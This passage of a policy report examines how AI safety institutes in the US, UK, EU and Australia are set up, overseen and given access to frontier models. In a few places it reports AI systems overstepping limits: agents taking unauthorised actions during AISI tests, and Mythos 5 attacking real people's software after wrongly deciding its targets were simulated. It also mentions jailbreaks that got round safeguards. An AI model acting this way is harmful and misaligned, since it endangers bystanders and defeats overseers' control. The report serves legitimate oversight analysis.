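Members showed less interest in how Congress would supervise the centre. They agreed to add standards for AI agents and research on explaining how models reach their answers. They also gave the centre the task of assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, which might in time be the most useful addition for legislators. Obernolte proposed more money and removing the limit of 15 specially paid experts, then withdrew both amendments because, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, nobody yet knew the right figures. Judging by the committee's summaries, none of the seven amendments to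 the substitute text dealt with publishing results, auditing the centre or widening its report to Congress.

The committee's record describes the substitute itself as making "conforming and technical changes", but it also dropped two duties. The mid-June draft had required the director to publish the centre's standards, guidelines and best practices, and to consult AI developers before doing so. In both versions the director "may" publish evaluation results but need not.

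The bill also says the commerce secretary may study whether to move CAISI from NIST to another part of the department or make it an agency of its own, and what further powers and money it might need. The study is optional, but if it takes place, the two committees must receive it within 30 days. According to Transformer, some members have privately discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, because they worry that a department responsible for promoting economic growth may not always put safety first.

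Moving CAISI to another department would also affect its oversight in Congress. The House science committee knows the centre because it oversees NIST. After a move, other committees would have a claim to the centre and would have to build up that knowledge from the beginning. The bills already go to different committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Energy and Commerce as the main committee for that bill and Science as an additional one, while Gottheimer's bill went partly to the Intelligence Committee. Each committee could end up knowing about only part of the centre's work.

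### What a law adds if access stays voluntary

Companies already sign voluntary agreements with CAISI. H.R. 9363 would let them continue but gives them no new reason to, so critics can fairly ask why Congress should pass it.

One test of the objection is what the bill would have changed in 2025 and 2026. It would have made evaluation a statutory duty, which would have made it harder for the administration to drop testing in favour of standards work, and it would have given CAISI's director a right to take part when the White House drew up its testing policy. It might not have prevented the renaming, since Trump let the Department of Defense call itself the Department of War in September 2025 without waiting for Congress to change its legal name.

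H.R. 9363 would have changed very little about publication. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That would still have been lawful under the bill, because it allows but does not require the director to publish, and the director works for the secretary. The bill also would not have stopped a company from withholding a model.

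The objection is largely right about access. It is weaker against putting the centre itself into law, which would give members a yearly report with a deadline and a list of duties to question the secretary about. Members could also gain more without compelling companies to do anything. The FRONTIER Act requires private assessors to describe in their reports any material limit on what a developer let them see. None of the American texts requires this of the government's own testers. Congress could ask it of CAISI, and Parliament of AISI, so that members would at least know which companies had refused or delayed access.

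### Britain's promised statute

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

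The government confirmed the plan in January 2025, in its reply to a report by the Commons science committee. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) summarises the reply. Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly publish a consultation on binding regulation. They also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. That phrase is more cautious than Kyle's speech and could describe a law much like H.R. 9363, which would make the institute permanent but let companies decide what access to give it.

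Four weeks later, Kyle renamed AISI and narrowed its work. The consultation did not appear that year. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament, which would also deal with copyright. By February 2026 Narayan saw no reason to change AISI's design. The government does not seem to have formally withdrawn the promise. In November 2026 the business committee called for a bill, but in December there was still none.

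Ministers had made both the institute and the promise, and could drop either. Committees reminded them of the promise, but a British committee can do little more. Any member of Congress can write a bill and hope to move it through committee, as Obernolte did. In the House of Commons, ministers control most of the timetable, so Parliament usually needs their help to pass a law that binds them.

Even if AISI had been set up by statute, Burnham could probably still have moved it to the Cabinet Office, because ministers can transfer statutory functions between departments by an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. But either House can normally annul such an order, so members would have had something to vote on. AISI's duties would also have moved with it, and its new department would have had no say over whether they continued.

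### Compulsory access in the European Union

The European Union has already made access a legal obligation. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes the European Commission responsible, through its AI Office, for supervising general-purpose AI models, including those behind all the leading chatbots. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check that it is complying with the act.

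Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents have not settled the matter or when it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

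Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether legal demands produce better evidence than voluntary requests.

The AI Office's powers are also limited. It has no general right to test every new model before release. It must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it must give the purpose of and reasons for any request for access. An institute with a good voluntary agreement may well see a new model sooner. The European powers are likely to matter most when a company has stopped cooperating, a situation in which AISI and CAISI have no legal power to obtain access.

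In Europe, access has a firmer legal basis than the office that uses it. The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, within one of its departments, and the AI Act gives most of the powers to the Commission as a whole. A future Commission could reorganise the office much as Burnham reorganised AISI, but it would still have to enforce the act.

The European Parliament follows this work mainly through its internal market and civil liberties committees, which handled the act and now run a joint working group on how the Commission is applying it. Members can also send written questions to the Commission and summon the responsible commissioner to a hearing. Parliament can dismiss the entire Commission as a last resort, but that threat is too drastic to be much use in a dispute about model testing.

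The European Parliament gave itself few regular reports. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must tell Parliament each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need to change. The AI Office can demand access, but the Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether the office has enough powers and resources. The act does not entitle members to see evaluation results, and Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets. H.R. 9363 would give Congress a yearly report, but from a centre that cannot demand access.

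### Whether the law would go out of date

Narayan's objection to "static forms of regulation" applies to some of these laws more than others. The EU's AI Act has already had this kind of trouble. In November 2025, less than 16 months after it took effect, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

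Those rules tell companies in detail how to build and document their products. A law about an institute can be much simpler. A duty to report to a committee every year, or to tell it when a company refuses access, would make as much sense in 2036 as in 2026. Long lists of tasks are more likely to become outdated, and the 27 duties in the Great American AI Act draft would probably need to be cut back within a few years. H.R. 9363 is already slightly out of date because the administration renamed CAISI a few months after the committee had approved a different name for it.

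Legislators can also leave the details that change fastest to officials. H.R. 9363 gives the centre 180 days to define which AI systems it covers and lets it update the definition. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the rules for developers' safety plans. It also requires a review every two years of the thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training, that decide which models and companies the law covers.

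That last provision is flawed because it lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The EU's act is more flexible because it lets the Commission change its computing threshold in either direction, subject to objections from Parliament or the member states, and designate individual models that fall below it.

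The American provisions on CAISI would also expire, after three years in the discussion draft and after five in H.R. 9363. An expiry date makes Congress review a law it might otherwise neglect and gives members an occasion to ask what the centre has achieved. But if Congress were too divided to renew the law in time, CAISI would lose its statutory basis without a vote, and its future would again depend on the administration in office.

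## The case for a separate regulator and independent testers

Gottheimer's bill would have one agency test a model and, in effect, decide whether its developer may release it. Other supporters of binding rules want to separate those jobs. They accept much of British ministers' defence of the voluntary system, including that companies are more open with AISI because it cannot punish them. But while AISI has no powers, nobody can act on what it learns. They would leave AISI to test models and give the powers to a different body.

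Separation might also protect the findings. If a bad test result led directly to a ban, the company and any minister who wanted its investment would have a strong reason to pressure the testers. A body that had approved a model might be slow to admit it had missed something. A legislature would gain a second source of information, because members could ask the regulator what it did about an AISI warning and ask AISI whether the regulator had understood it. However, the two bodies could blame each other, so the law would have to specify which of them decides.

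### What the business committee proposed

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest British case for separation in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe.

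At the hearing, the companies assured members that they would not release unsafe models. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave the recent example of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the company had scrapped because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety. But OpenAI set the standard, judged its own model against it and could have decided the other way. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and that each decides whether its own systems meet them.

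The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a statutory power to gain access to models.
3. Developers do not have to let anyone independent verify their safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
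5. Developers can release a high-risk system without a safety assessment that outsiders have examined.
6. They have no general duty to report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for models whose release nobody can reverse, such as those with published weights.
9. People who suffer harm lack clear routes to redress, and the law on liability is inadequate.
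10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

AISI could not fix most of these even with a much larger budget and perfect access. Better tests would not show a company how much risk the public will accept, or compensate someone harmed by a model. The fourth weakness also shows the limits of testing before release, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before offering it to customers.

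The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

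Ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Elected politicians, rather than unelected specialists, would then make value judgements such as how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable in exchange for faster medical research. The committee also thinks that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

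Besides the regulator, the committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, new criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It warns that none of these would be enough without the others.

The committee makes a stronger case for the problem than for its proposed solution. Anyone can confirm from the statute book that no public body has these powers. It is harder to establish whether a separate regulator would use them well, and the committee had less evidence on this. None of the 11 witnesses on 13 October worked for a regulator, although the committee also took written evidence.

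Burnham's announcements at the end of November would combine some of the roles that the committee wants to keep apart. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the prime minister has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. AISI would therefore propose standards as well as test the companies' models and advise them. None of these roles involves enforcement, but if a standard turned out to be too weak, AISI would be poorly placed to criticise it, having proposed it.

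### One body for everything

Two months before the business committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposed a different arrangement. Its inquiry, which began in July 2025, was much longer, with ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. It also dealt with different harms, mainly discrimination, loss of privacy, and the difficulty of challenging a computer's decision when nobody can explain it.

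The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body, set up by statute, to oversee AI in every sector. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, ban products or order their withdrawal, publish binding codes of practice, punish companies that break them, and order remedies for individuals who could not afford a court case.

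The same body would therefore both test and enforce, contrary to the business committee's plan. But the Joint Committee would also keep AISI, establish it in law and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. Britain would then have two public bodies with a legal role in testing, and Parliament would have to decide whose decision on a frontier model would be final.

Computer Weekly reports that existing regulators told the Joint Committee they preferred a coordinating body, with stronger links between regulators, to a single regulator. They have an interest in keeping their jurisdiction, but they also have a serious argument, since AI in a hospital raises different problems from AI in a bank. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, likewise warn that a central body could lack specialist knowledge of each industry.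 That objection has less force against the business committee's proposed regulator, which would deal mainly with developers of high-risk systems rather than every organisation that uses them.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI itself the regulator and let it set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would keep scarce experts in one place, and they wouldn't need to explain technical findings to a second agency. The government has promised to strengthen AISI's voluntary role with developers, which is very different from giving it enforcement powers, although ControlAI describes this as a promise to make AISI a statutory body. ControlAI's plan would also put the regulator under a government department, so its independence would depend on how far the law restrained ministers.

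Australia is moving towards a separate AI safety regulator, though none of the proposals described here are law yet. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government announced on 10 November that frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements. Four weeks earlier, a parliamentary committee had sent the prime minister similar early recommendations. In its final report, the committee also asks for more money for Australia's existing AI Safety Institute.

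| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the limits | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business committee (UK) | AISI and independent evaluators | Ministers | A new regulator |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights (UK) | A new body, and AISI for powerful models | Parliament, and the new body through its codes | The new body |
| ControlAI (UK) | AISI | AISI | AISI |
| Australian government | Independent evaluators | Government, through national AI standards | A new regulator |

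### Licensed private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks a developer's safety claims, under a government licence in most proposals. The idea owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a ceiling on the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Private firms apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. Developers must hire a licensed firm, and the government inspects the firms and can withdraw their licences. The firms could write detailed rules as well as check compliance, which is more than most later proposals allow.

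The case for private verifiers is mainly practical. Private firms can pay higher salaries than the civil service, and several firms competing over methods might improve them faster than one government laboratory. Government would need only enough expertise to judge the verifiers, which would still be difficult but should be easier than judging the models.

Competition could also make the verifiers worse. A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier will tend to prefer a lenient one. Company auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded the next year by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's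 members and forwards its annual report to Congress. Legislators can question the board when audits fail, though they still don't oversee the auditors directly.

The FRONTIER Act's checks on private assessors would give Congress something similar for AI. Parliament could have the business committee's regulator license verifiers, and hold the regulator accountable for their work. If companies could hire any verifier they liked, with no licensing authority, members would have nobody in government to hold responsible.

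TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements, independent assessments, and rules for when AI development should slow or stop. It adds that rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than smaller competitors. Stigler expected industries to seek this sort of advantage from regulation. OpenAI's proposal may still be sound, but legislators have good reason not to let the largest developers define who must comply and what counts as an adequate check.

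### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already work inside the companies, without any new law. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

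OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These people may see things that a government institute with a few weeks' access to a model would miss, such as how staff use an unreleased system or what they said when a safety test went badly. This is directly relevant to the business committee's fourth weakness. The right to publish without a veto is also a real concession, because a company cannot simply suppress an unwelcome report.

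But the terms let the companies control what legislators most need to check. A reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether the missing paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company. If the evaluator agrees to a delay, it could last until the model is on sale. The agreed scope matters even more, since evaluators can report only on what they have been able to examine.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits the kind of access they have, but bank examiners work for public agencies that have a legal right to a bank's records and can order it to change its conduct. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and Congress can call the agency's leaders to explain what the inspectors miss. METR's staff do not answer to a legislature through a public agency. Congress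 could subpoena them, but a UK parliamentary committee can do little more than invite a Californian organisation to give evidence.

Legislators could close most of this gap without making the evaluators civil servants. A law could entitle a regulator to the unredacted report, require the company to give reasons for each redaction, and require evaluators to tell the regulator if the company ended their access. The Australian committee's proposals would partly achieve this. The committee wants embedded evaluators with employee-like access as part of a compulsory scheme, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

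### What happened when governments split agencies

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known example of an agency with conflicting duties. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 it had to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and also protect the public from it. By the early 1970s critics accused it of neglecting safety. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of its own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. Research and development went to a new energy agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975.

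Congress made two further choices that would matter for AI. It gave the new regulator its own research office, so it would not have to rely entirely on the agency that promoted reactors. It also required the regulator to report significant safety events, called "abnormal occurrences", to Congress every three months, so members no longer had to wait for a minister or a whistleblower to tell them about these events.

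The split did not quickly change the regulator's attitudes. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator. Much of the staff had come from the old agency's regulatory side. The report concluded that the regulator could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. Congress had a similar problem, because the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy had also been one of its main champions. Congress did not dissolve the committee until 1977.

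Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service by order in 1982. The agency had a financial conflict of interest because it policed the safety of oil companies' offshore rigs while also leasing them the seabed and collecting billions of dollars in royalties. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on one of those rigs, the Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers and began an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted 87 days. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up on 19 May, while the well was still leaking. By October 2011 three separate bodies handled leasing, revenue and safety.

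A presidential commission agreed in *Deep Water* (2011) that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety regulation, but it also blamed a shortage of money, training and technical expertise, none of which separation could supply. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not dealt with long-standing deficiencies in its investigations and enforcement. The commission had also wanted Congress to create a more independent safety agency, with a director on a fixed term. Congress did not, and a later secretary could reverse the reorganisation as easily as Salazar had made it.

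Both cases support taking safety work away from people whose job is to promote an industry or collect money from it. That applies more directly to CAISI than to AISI, since CAISI is the industry's main contact in a department that exists to promote commerce, and H.R. 9363 would at least let the secretary study a move. But the cases don't support separating enforcement from testing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conducts research, inspects plants, writes rules and punishes violations, and the offshore safety bureau inspects and enforces. Both agencies are closer to the Joint Committee's single body than to the business committee's plan.

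Aviation offers a better precedent for the business committee. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents but cannot make or enforce rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1974 Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department, partly because an investigation may show that the department's own rules were at fault. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days. Parliament could put a similar duty on an AI regulator that received a warning from AISI. However, the board can subpoena evidence instead of relying on goodwill, and access to a crashed aircraft is usually easier to get than access to an unreleased model.

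### Would a new regulator know enough?

A regulator that opened in 2027 would have no experienced staff and no relationships with the companies. It would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI, and might well hire AISI's own staff. On this view, Britain would pay for two weak bodies instead of one good one.

Many of the regulator's decisions would not require frontier expertise. Lawyers and ordinary inspectors can establish whether a company reported an incident on time, refused access to an evaluator or released a model without the required assessment. But deciding whether to halt a training run is much harder. The company's best engineers would argue that there was no danger, and a regulator that could only repeat AISI's conclusions would struggle to answer them. The regulator would need its own technical team, as Congress recognised when it gave the nuclear regulator a research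 office.

The regulator would also have to use AISI's findings without discouraging companies from sharing information with AISI. Companies would soon be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator if it passed on everything it learned, but the regulator would have little information if AISI passed on nothing. The Australian committee has suggested a compromise for certain incident reports. When a company had to disclose information about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to penalise it, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. Parliament could protect disclosures to AISI in a similar way, with an exception for immediate danger.

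Legal powers would reduce dependence on the companies but not remove it. The business committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop such a firm from selling a model in Britain, and the threat might be enough to obtain documents or a test. If the firm refused, British users would lose the product while the rest of the world kept it. A ban would do little to restrict the use of a model with published weights, because anyone could already have copied them.

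Foreign governments can also obstruct testing. The Indian Express mentions reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British statute could not have overruled that request, but it could have let a regulator keep those models off the British market until AISI had tested them. Doing so would have hurt British businesses somewhat and might have strained relations with Washington.

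In June, a peer described to the House of Lords a case in which Anthropic released a model although AISI had found a way round its safeguards. A regulator would have made more difference there than independent testers, because AISI had already done the testing but nobody in Britain had the authority to decide whether the release should go ahead.

Parliament would then have to oversee that authority as well as AISI. The Australian committee proposed a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which could question the regulator and the testers together. Westminster has no such committee. If ministers attached the regulator to the business department while AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office, the business committee would have a formal right to examine the regulator but would still question AISI only on its own initiative.

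## Does dependence on access change what an institute tests and says?

A company that can withdraw access may influence an institute without asking it for anything. The institute might never see a particular model, or might see it late, too briefly, or only with the safeguards on. Or it might see everything and then tone down what it publishes so that the company will invite it back.

Only an institute and the companies have the list of models it tested before release. If that list were public, anyone could compare it with the major releases and would easily see which models the institute hadn't tested.

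Late or limited access can affect how long testers have and which version of a model they use, and these details can change the result. In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before. If its true success rate was three in ten, testers with time for only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing this ability. That chance would have fallen to about 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

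Testers also need more time as safeguards improve. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's red-teamers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats all of a model's safety rules, but needed several hours by December 2025. A tester with only an afternoon might wrongly conclude that the newer safeguards could not be broken.

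It is much harder to prove that an institute softened its findings, because a published report doesn't show what was removed. An auditor could compare what the institute told a company in private with what it later published. Outsiders could run a weaker test by checking whether the institute is gentler with companies it depends on than with developers whose models anyone can download.

### The promises of 2023 and the doubts of 2024

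The first promise of access came before AISI existed. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, according to the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023). "Priority access" does not necessarily mean access before a model is released.

The Bletchley Park summit that November produced something closer to a commitment. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative at the summit, told the Commons science committee that nine developers had agreed "to work with Governments" on testing models for the most extreme risks before deployment. A minister described the same agreement to the Commons as "Government-led testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023), which is a stronger claim because it puts government in charge.

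Within six months there were doubts about whether the companies were keeping to the agreement. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test an unreleased model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. When MPs questioned the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, in the Commons that month, she did not confirm which models the institute would test before release. The results the institute published in May covered five models already on the market.

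The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, said the reported lack of access would be a major concern if the reports were accurate. It added that condition because its main evidence was a news story. The committee asked the government to say which unreleased models the institute had tested, how, and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made or declined to make changes as a result. It wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

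Those questions would have exposed missing models and ignored warnings, but not reports that had been softened. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the promised models and got no response (*Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). A general election followed, and the new government replied in January 2025. Fourteen months after the summit, work on securing access agreements with developers was continuing, according to *Governance of AI*, a summary of the reply by the law firm Wiggin.

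Testing before release had begun by then. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The voluntary promise had therefore produced access, but slowly, and Parliament had no reliable way to follow its progress.

### Wider access in 2025 and early 2026

Access widened during 2025, though ministers would not say how far. In January 2026 a member noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities.

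Ministers spoke more openly when the news was good. In April the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* announced that AISI had tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at cyber-attack than any model it had assessed before. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In May Narayan told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, which could mean anything from full testing to a brief conversation.

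The same exchange showed why the difference matters. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member, said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Because ministers would not say which of xAI's models AISI had tested, members could not tell whether the testers had missed the problem, had been looking for other dangers or had never seen the version that produced the images.

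### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In July 2026 the science committee warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. WiredGov's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* reports that the committee cited recent American restrictions on some AI models. These were the June export controls, which temporarily cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

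On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. It also reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that the institute lacked access and said this was because Anthropic had restricted the model to American organisations.

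Anthropic's reasons are less certain because it did not publicly explain why it left out AISI. Its launch announcement, quoted in enikos.gr's Greek news story *ΗΠΑ*, said the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. Anthropic had used similar words about the previous version in June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this. A company that had needed approval to serve American customers in June would have been wary of sending a newer model to a foreign government in September. Government pressure, or the expectation of it, is therefore a more likely cause than a quarrel with AISI, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

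Evidence of direct pressure followed on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for an American review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Politico's sources were a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources were anonymous, but their agreement is fairly good evidence that the White House made the request.

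The evidence that the companies complied is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed whether it had withheld its models from AISI.

The American official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in early September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week. These statements could both be true if American officials finished reviewing Astra and then let OpenAI share it with AISI. In that case, the policy does not stop British testing, but AISI gets only the time left before launch.

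Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom TNW quotes, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If an American review used up the available time, a model could therefore be tested less thoroughly than before. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects Washington to go further, because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thinks no serious British strategy can rely on AISI for more than two years.

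In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the newest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example could not show that access to those companies' models had recovered. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. De Zoete's letter is the better kind of disclosure because members learned from it about a model that AISI did not have.

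Parliament needs to know who decided to refuse access because the remedy depends on who made the decision. A law could require a company that sells models in Britain to explain its refusal. American officials do not answer to Parliament, so if they were responsible, Burnham would have to raise the matter with Trump.

### AISI's criticism of the companies

AISI's publications are the best evidence that it does not soften its findings much. According to the New York Times article, it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests.

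The most telling case came after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). An institute anxious to regain Anthropic's favour would be unlikely to name the model in the title. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

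Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI after AISI's criticism in August, but a rule that kept the model inside the United States explains this better than retaliation does. AISI had also criticised OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had received the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

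There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on these publications. The July incident involved outsiders, so AISI would have found it hard to keep quiet, and Anthropic had published a review of four incidents of its own by the time the October report appeared. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so the blame did not fall on one company alone. In other cases the public never learns which company is at fault. A New York Times journalist watched AISI's red team get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, but the newspaper agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot. That was probably the right decision, but it also spared the company some embarrassment.

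### Why an institute might stay silent

An institute may be tempted to soften a finding even if the company never threatens it or drops a hint. In an example with invented numbers, an institute has found a fault, and publishing its criticism would be worth 5 points to the public. It also hopes to carry out 10 future tests worth 1 point each. If it publishes, it has a 60% chance of losing all of them, so its expected loss is 60% of 10, or 6 points. That is more than the 5 points gained by publishing, so the institute stays silent.

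Now suppose a law gives the institute a right of access, which cuts the chance of losing the tests to 10%. The expected loss falls to 1 point, so the institute publishes.

| Invented example | Value of publishing | Chance of losing 10 tests | Expected loss | Net value of publishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | 5 | 60% | 6 | −1 | Stay silent |
| Legal right of access | 5 | 10% | 1 | +4 | Publish |

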